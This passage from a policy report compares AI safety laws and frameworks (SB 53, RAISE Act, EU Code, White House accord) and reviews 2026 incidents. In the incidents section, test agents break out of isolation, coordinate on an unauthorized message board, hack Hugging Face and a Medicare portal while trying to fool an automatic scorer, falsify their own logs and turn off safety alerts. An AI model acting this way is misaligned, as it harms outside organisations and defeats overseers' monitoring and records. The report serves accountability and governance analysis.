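Under SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, California can fine a large AI developer for breaking a promise in its published safety framework. Some of the promises compared above are therefore now binding. But no law requires a complete program like the one a bank must have. Legislators have mostly required developers to publish frameworks and protect employees who report dangers, and have largely left decisions about safety officers, training and internal audit to the companies.

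### Who has to comply

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its stricter duties apply to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), penalties depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue for them.

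New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as very similar to SB 53, except that developers must write more detailed frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a third law of this kind, SB 315, in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Its safety rules apply to companies that have used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model available in the EU, unless the AI Office exempts them. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has declined and must show compliance in another way. Enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For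 a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is up to $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

| Element | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Other instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Developer must describe its thresholds; several tiers are optional | Tiers for each major risk | New York and Illinois also require frameworks |
| Safety officer | No named officer, only "internal governance practices" | A senior person to monitor risk | None |
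| Staff training | None, apart from notice of whistleblower rights | No set course, but staff should understand the framework | None |
| Internal audit | None | Someone to assure the board that risk processes are adequate | White House accord: an internal checking team (voluntary) |
| External audit | Developer must describe its use of third parties | Outside evaluators test most new models | Illinois: yearly independent audit from 2028; White House accord: outside assessment (voluntary) |
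| Staff reporting | Anonymous channel and protection from retaliation | Reporting channels and no retaliation | None |

Several provisions in the companies' programs are minimum requirements under California's SB 53. OpenAI's governance framework requires a yearly assessment, allows 30 days to publish a change and the reasons for it, and sets a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. All three closely follow the law. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board about reports from staff also resemble one of the law's requirements.

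### Responsibility and risk culture in the EU Code

The Code is far more specific than the American laws about who should do what inside a company. Measure 8.1 sets out four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring risk management, and giving assurance that it is adequate. This is close to the three lines model with a board committee above it.

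A signatory can satisfy the measure by giving the monitoring role to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development. That would avoid the conflicting duties that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers have reportedly had, though Anthropic could also comply by giving the role to someone other than its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the same measure, an internal audit function would support whoever provides the assurance.

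Measure 8.2 requires developers to give the people who manage risk enough resources. Measure 8.3 concerns what the Code calls a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions about risk, and the people who assess risk have the independence and incentives to judge it accurately. One sign of such a culture is an anonymous survey showing that staff understand the framework and feel comfortable raising concerns. Of the legal instruments in the table, the Code comes closest to requiring training. A survey may be a better test than a training requirement, because staff can complete a course without learning anything.

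The Code also has stricter rules for outside testing. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators unless a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. The requirement to use outside evaluators covers tests of the model, not checks of the developer's procedures.

### Turning a company's promises into law

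California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for model weights and risks from internal use. But the law does not set a standard for the contents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature's analysis of the final bill, states that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

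A developer therefore writes most of the rules that the state can punish it for breaking, which gives it a reason to write loose ones. Suppose a developer expects that, if it promises to test every model each quarter, it will have a 20% chance of missing one deadline in a year. That promise would carry an expected fine of up to $200,000 a year, while a promise to test "regularly" would carry almost no risk of a fine.

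The maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue, even for a company that only just counts as large, which earns about $1.4 million a day. If breaking a promise let such a company launch two weeks earlier, the extra revenue might well exceed the fine. The law also does not specify how to count violations. If a company skipped a promised test on ten models, a court might find one violation or ten.

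Lawsuits also bring legal costs and bad publicity, and company lawyers tend to dislike any promise that could lead to one. SB 53 may therefore discourage developers from writing strict promises more than it discourages them from breaking existing ones. It is hard to know how strong this effect is, because developers were already weakening their frameworks for other reasons.

A developer can legally have weak rules or weaken the ones it has, but its framework must still address all ten subjects. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also cannot make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

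### Two frameworks at one company

A developer can also keep its legal commitments in a separate document from its more ambitious promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes Anthropic's two documents as evidence that companies will write one submission for the law and another "for real." He worries that developers could game a legal requirement for risk reports in the same way.

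There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally binding document. A company can try strict rules in the voluntary policy, admit when it misses them, and change them without having lawyers review every sentence. If every commitment had been legally binding, Anthropic might not have published its 2024 list of missed deadlines and incomplete tests. But this arrangement may leave California unable to enforce the promises that matter most.

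The legally required framework and the voluntary policy may not be completely separate. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition too, so the Attorney General could argue that the company must comply with both documents. The ban on misleading statements is also broad enough to cover a company's claims about its voluntary policy. To avoid a dispute, a developer could state in each document which of its promises it considers legally binding.

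### Protection for employees

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees," the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule. A developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

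Other employees in California have narrower protection under an older law, which covers reports of legal violations. SB 53 widened that protection indirectly by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Breaching a framework is now a legal violation, and Kodama and Chen explain that any California-based employee can report it to the government. A vague framework therefore also gives employees fewer violations to report. The Anthropic engineer in the earlier example, who found a filter switched off, might be protected only if the promise to run the filter was in the compliance framework and not just in the voluntary policy.

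Large developers must give covered employees an internal channel for making anonymous reports. They must send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report is about. Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by keeping a notice posted in the workplace or by writing to them each year.

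If an employee sues for retaliation, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. These rules matter because an employer can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone. The employee can also ask a court to step in while the case is pending, and can recover legal fees if she wins.

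This part of the law protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR about a danger could not rely on it. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, so they are not covered.

The EU Code commits signatories not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. It also calls for signatories to inform workers every year of the company's whistleblower policy. Since August 2026, people whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection under the EU's whistleblowing directive.

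### Who must hire an auditor

California's *SB 53* would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an earlier Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young audit industry time to grow. Lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential.

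Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year from 2028. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the law also sets rules on auditors' access, record keeping and publishing results. The coalition advocates such laws and advised lawmakers on the Illinois bill. If the audits begin on time, they will start two years before the audits California abandoned would have.

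California has since regulated auditors instead of requiring developers to hire them. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, which check whether developers follow safety rules. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

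These measures could help Illinois, where developers will need auditors by 2028. But registration might discourage small research groups if it takes a lot of money or paperwork. Even with a registry or mandatory audits, auditors would still have an incentive to please their clients unless lawmakers also changed who selects and pays them.

### What California has left to settle

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to verify their claims. The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says more should follow.

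Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point to early choices that will shape the law for years, such as which companies it covers, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. The level of detail probably matters most for enforcement, because a state that accepts the word "regularly" in a company's framework this year will find it harder to demand a specific date next year.

The Carnegie report finds that California needs stronger capacity for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. SB 53 leaves a gap in incident reporting because it treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. By the time anyone was hurt, officials would have lost their best chance to limit the damage. Signatories to the EU Code must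 report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days.

Some better evidence should become available from 1 January 2027, when California officials must start giving the legislature and governor yearly summaries of the incidents and employee reports they have reviewed. Large developers already send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but these summaries are not public.

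People with the expertise to carry out such a law often move between government, research and the companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't show that its advice is biased.

### The White House Accord

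On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence." Microsoft and Amazon, which have also published safety frameworks, are not among the signatories. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agrees to:

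1. put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work;
4. designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

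The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding." It includes no penalties and names no agency to supervise the signatories. According to the National Law Review, it also does not set testing methods, require companies to publish the audits, or explain what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The companies promise to meet to develop standards and best practices, so they may help write the standards for their own audits.

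The wording of the third layer is also weaker than it looks, because the outside auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended," and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer whose filters were designed to stop 60% of dangerous requests could pass if they did so. The auditor would need a separate standard to judge whether 60% is enough.

California law may give the accord some indirect force. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could violate SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company that made no public claims about its progress would avoid this problem, but its silence would be noticeable. The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

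### Federal proposals

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring safety frameworks or audits. The White House issued an executive order in early June 2026, and the administration drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups were still asking the president to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, claims that the administration regularly prevents releases using unspecified criteria. If so, the government is restricting developers without published rules, and neither employees nor auditors can tell whether a company has complied.

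Members of Congress and companies have made competing proposals. In the same week in June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put forward a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

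ARI's own blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, most directly addresses the weaknesses of state law. It would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its framework, which none of the American laws in the table does. It would also separate two questions that SB 53 combines. Examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework, and the government would judge whether the framework is good enough. The regulator would set minimum standards and could not lower the level of safety they provide, so a developer would gain much less by writing loose promises.

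The government would do all the examinations at first. If a sound market for private verifiers developed, each developer could later choose one verifier for each type of risk, and the government would assign another. This would use part of what worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat. The plan would require a regulator that could hire enough experts. ARI does not assume the private market will ever be good enough to take over most of the work.

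On 30 November, Dario Amodei published his own proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose major incidents.
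- The government or approved third parties would test models and audit developers, and officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
- After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Officials could stop training or deployment if a model's safety and security did not match its capabilities.

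These principles go well beyond SB 53, especially by giving officials the power to stop training. Anthropic is itself trying out a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. None of the five principles, as Mynavi News describes them, calls for a designated officer, staff training or internal audit. Amodei would mostly strengthen external checks, perhaps because officials can verify those more easily.

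A federal law could also weaken state requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could replace its requirements with weaker ones. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness. ARI would also let states set stricter rules, but where a state's rule was equivalent to federal law or less demanding, complying with federal law would be enough. A broader override could cancel Illinois's yearly audits before the first one took place.

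## How did the programs perform in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents at several developers broke into outside computer systems. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through long tasks on its own. The break-ins described here happened while the companies were training or testing models, but many of the frameworks' firmest rules apply later, when a company decides whether to release a model.

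### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it did not plan to release. It had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show what the models could really do. Hundreds of agents got out of the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives these dates:

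| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led staff to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
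| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not notice the agents breaking into Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff connected that activity to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |
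| 21 July | – | Told the public |

OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the attack, the first about six weeks earlier. On 5 July, they dealt with the security flaw, but the leaders handling the outage did not realize that agents had been communicating through a message board, which other employees had seen in May and June.

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," and in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have" done so.

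OpenAI staff moved quickly once they understood what had happened, telling Hugging Face within about a day of the last alert. But that alert was about activity on OpenAI's own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

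### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

A warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose monitoring detects 90% of escapes and staff stop the run after 40% of the warnings. They then stop 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of escapes. Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 40%, while doubling the share of warnings that staff act on would raise it to 72%.

OpenAI has tried to improve both. It expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitoring for this kind of behavior. An earlier page would also have helped only if staff had responded differently from those on call in June.

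The new rule for responders may therefore matter more. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be sufficient grounds under the new rule.

OpenAI may already have missed this deadline. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's allegation that, during a training run on 20 September, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If this was a severe alert and somebody received it promptly, the response came about an hour and a half after the deadline.

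OpenAI said in August that it was building tools to stop tests across the company. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which it calls "a new way to track and stop AI workloads" on its *Safety* page. Such tools depend on monitoring that agents cannot disable. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing coding tasks had weakened and turned off some of its internal alerts, according to IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

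### What METR could investigate

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behavior during its own inquiry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

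The agents also researched how to falsify the logs of their own actions. METR found small falsified entries in roughly 7% of the logs it evaluated. This matters to internal auditors as well as technical monitors, because both rely on logs to establish what happened.

OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but it did not assess whether staff responded adequately, which would have been more useful for judging the safety program.

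OpenAI cooperated within those limits. It invited the researchers back twice and gave them fuller logs after they pointed out gaps. It could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work, but METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

METR disclosed two other weaknesses. It worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and this concern affected some of its judgments about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the logs. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had misled it.

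A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the U.S. agency that investigates transport accidents. METR has also called for deeper investigations, which would examine whether training had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

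### The Medicare portal

The intrusion into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, was smaller, but OpenAI took much longer to notify the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

- On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
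- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review of past training and test runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline.
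- On 19 September, the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. Better monitoring might have helped OpenAI find it sooner. The delay in reporting was a failure of procedure, because the security team had already recorded the breach. OpenAI published its two accounts of the Hugging Face attack about halfway through that delay.

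OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. The company deserves some credit for finding and reporting the breach at all.

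OpenAI now promises to notify victims even when it has only partial information. Kwon told the hearing that the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more.

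OpenAI officials chose not to disclose at least one other case, in which the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, according to a Reuters report described in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported.

On 16 September, the company published criteria for disclosing such cases, along with six new reports. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, employees can now flag possible incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate. Staff have a clearer way to report incidents than they had in May, though those leaders might still dismiss a warning that later proves important.

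### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed three breaches by its own models on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. The earliest test took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Mythos 5 also published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

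Anthropic responded by halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. Its transfer of staff to safety projects and its training delay, both described above, came later.

Meta has also found that its systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI were among the companies that reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express.

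Several developers had similar failures, so OpenAI's culture cannot be the whole explanation. Developers weaken a model's safeguards when they test its most dangerous abilities, so the isolation around the test has to be stronger than usual. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers. With these in place, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. But a developer that always tested with those protections would not learn what an attacker could do after removing them.

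### The pauses and the shelved release

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used the two-week training pause to move staff to security and alignment work. It said this work had caused significant costs and delays.

The escape on 20 September led to a broader pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

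Three days after news of that pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case in 2026 of an internal test stopping a release. OpenAI acted without waiting for a customer to be harmed, even though it was competing with Anthropic and Google.

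### What did officers, boards and auditors do?

OpenAI writes in its technical report that its investigation and fixes went through its established governance processes. It describes the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, but does not appear to give a date on which either body objected to anything or ordered a halt. There also seems to be no public record of whether the two bodies heard about the warnings in May and June, approved the restart on 7 July, or decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

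It is also unclear what OpenAI's Head of Preparedness did, and the company's account mentions no internal auditor. The same uncertainty applies to what Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and board did about the three breaches there. They may all have done a great deal in private, but outsiders cannot use these incidents to judge whether the officers and committees had any power.

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Presumably the rules were not clear enough in July. The Australian government has had to release almost 100 pages showing which of its officials knew about the Medicare breach and when. OpenAI could answer most of the questions about its board and safety officers by releasing a similar account.

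### California's lawsuit

A lawsuit might force OpenAI to produce some of those records. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public and knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

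California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of only about a third. The larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. NPR reports that California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

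OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behavior, and pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and new disclosure rules. No court has ruled on the allegations.

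California's two claims against OpenAI are reportedly for unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than for breaking a published safety framework under SB 53. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total across both entities would be $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost far more.

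### Did the programs fail or work?

The case that the programs failed is strongest for July. OpenAI's staff saw the dangerous behavior and could have stopped the tests, but they let the tests continue or restart until another company was harmed. The long delay in telling the victim of the Medicare breach is further evidence of failure. Anthropic's three breaches suggest that a developer with a more detailed safety policy can have similar problems.

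Defenders of the programs can point to the pauses, the searches of old records and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. They can also argue that public evidence is biased toward failure. The victim of a break-in may report it, while an agent that a monitor stops in time usually leaves no public trace. But developers also choose which of their failures to disclose, so the public record could omit failures as well as successes.

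On this evidence, OpenAI's program failed to contain models during testing and later worked as a check on release. It is harder to tell how much credit the program deserves for the later success, because OpenAI's managers also had reasons to be careful that were unrelated to the safety framework. They shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after a public scandal, while outsiders were investigating it and days after another escape. The July tests better show how the program worked under ordinary conditions, because the staff who let them continue did not yet know that outsiders would be watching.

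## Which elements of regulated-sector compliance programs transfer?

OpenAI's staff saw warnings before the attack on Hugging Face but apparently had no clear rule that made them stop the tests. Banks, aircraft makers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have worked under detailed safety or compliance rules for decades. An AI developer could copy the wording of those rules in an afternoon, but much of their effect may come from conditions that the developer can't copy:

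- **A license the company can lose.** A laboratory needs government permission to keep anthrax. No American or European law requires a license to train a frontier model.
- **Agreed measures.** An inspector can weigh a toxin. Experts still disagree about how to measure a model's ability to help someone make one.
- **Incident data.** Aviation has decades of reports on accidents and near misses. AI developers began disclosing theirs in any number only in 2026.
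- **A professional body.** Internal auditors have the IIA. People who test models for dangerous capabilities have no equivalent.
- **Liability.** Prosecutors can charge a bank with running an inadequate program. AI developers face modest fines under SB 53, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show whether they risk much more.

### Tiers: biosafety levels

American laboratories use four biosafety levels, each with stricter requirements for working practices, equipment and building design than the one below. The federal manual that describes the levels is advisory. The binding rules for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins*, under which laboratories must have a biosafety plan "commensurate with the risk" and should consider the manual when they write it.

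These rules also have tiers. Any laboratory with a listed agent has to lock it up and restrict access to people the government has approved. For Tier 1 agents, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus, a laboratory also needs at least three security barriers and an alarm system. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they arrive. Smallpox requires a fourth barrier, and staff with unescorted access to it need a Top Secret clearance.

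An inspector can count barriers and time the guards, but would find nothing to count in a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

Regulators can be this precise because laboratories usually know which agents and toxins they hold. The rules exempt small amounts of toxin by weight, so one investigator may hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin but only 1 milligram of botulinum toxin. AI has no comparable measure of danger. SB 53 covers developers based on the computing power they use, which is a poor guide to whether a model can help with a weapon.

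The other condition is the license. A laboratory can't hold a listed agent without a certificate of registration, which lasts at most three years. If the government revokes it, the laboratory must stop work immediately, even if it appeals. Certain experiments, such as deliberately making some agents resistant to drugs, need separate approval in advance.

AI developers have already adopted risk tiers, and they could add numerical security requirements without waiting for better measures of danger. A developer could specify, for example, how many people must approve copying a model's weights and how quickly staff must stop a runaway agent. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts is one such requirement. Advance approval of dangerous work, by contrast, needs somebody outside the company with the legal power to refuse.

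A smaller provision, on weakened pathogens, would suit AI well. The government can exempt a weakened strain, but the full rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence. Developers follow similar logic when they assess a model without its safeguards. They could extend it by reassessing a model after any substantial further training.

### The officer: two models

American bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets must have a chief risk officer with experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms (Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk-management and risk committee requirements*, 2023). The officer oversees company-wide risk limits and the testing of controls, and must report weaknesses to the board's risk committee and resolve them promptly.

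A bank's chief risk officer reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so the chief executive cannot decide alone whether the board hears a warning. The bank must also pay the officer in a way that is consistent with assessing its risks objectively. The committee deals only with risk management and gets a report from the officer at least every quarter. Its chair can't have worked for the bank in the previous three years.

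These provisions give the officer a hearing, but they don't give her a veto or specify who can dismiss her.

The Responsible Official at a pathogen laboratory has a stronger position. The government must approve the official after a security check. The official must have authority to act for the laboratory and be physically present there. The official must also ensure that someone inspects every registered space each year and that the laboratory corrects any faults. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* adds that the official must be able to influence operations, personnel and facilities directly. According to the program's *FAQ*, a laboratory that gives its official too little authority "has failed in one of its primary responsibilities."

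A laboratory that dismisses its Responsible Official must notify the government immediately, and it can keep using its pathogens only if it appoints another approved person. The rules let laboratories have approved alternates, so a determined director could still replace an official who refused to cooperate, but the government would know and could ask why.

An AI developer could adopt both banking provisions without any new law. Anthropic, for example, could publish a rule that its Responsible Scaling Officer reports to a board committee as well as to the chief executive. The rule on pay would be more disruptive, because senior staff at AI companies often own shares. If a safety officer had $20 million in shares and a successful launch would raise their value by 3%, blocking it would cost her $600,000, more than the $555,000 salary OpenAI advertised for its Head of Preparedness.

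The protections around dismissal depend on a government agency to approve the replacement. A developer could partly imitate them by promising to announce its safety officer's departure within a day and to let the officer publish a statement.

### Training: laboratories and airlines

The pathogen rules are far more specific about training than anything AI developers have published. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, training must cover biosafety, security and emergencies, and must fit each person's work. Staff must complete it before they enter an area where anyone handles or stores a listed agent. They must take a refresher every year or when the laboratory significantly changes its plans. The laboratory must record what it taught each person and how it verified that they understood.

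Laboratories must also hold drills at least once a year to test their security, biosafety and emergency plans. They record who took part, what went wrong and what they did about it. Staff receive the contact details of two government hotlines where they can report safety concerns anonymously.

Most of this would transfer easily, because AI developers already control who can use their sensitive systems. A company could withhold access to model weights until an engineer passes a practical test, much as a laboratory keeps untrained people out of a room. The hospital phishing experiment described earlier suggests that developers should put more effort into drills than into yearly refresher courses.

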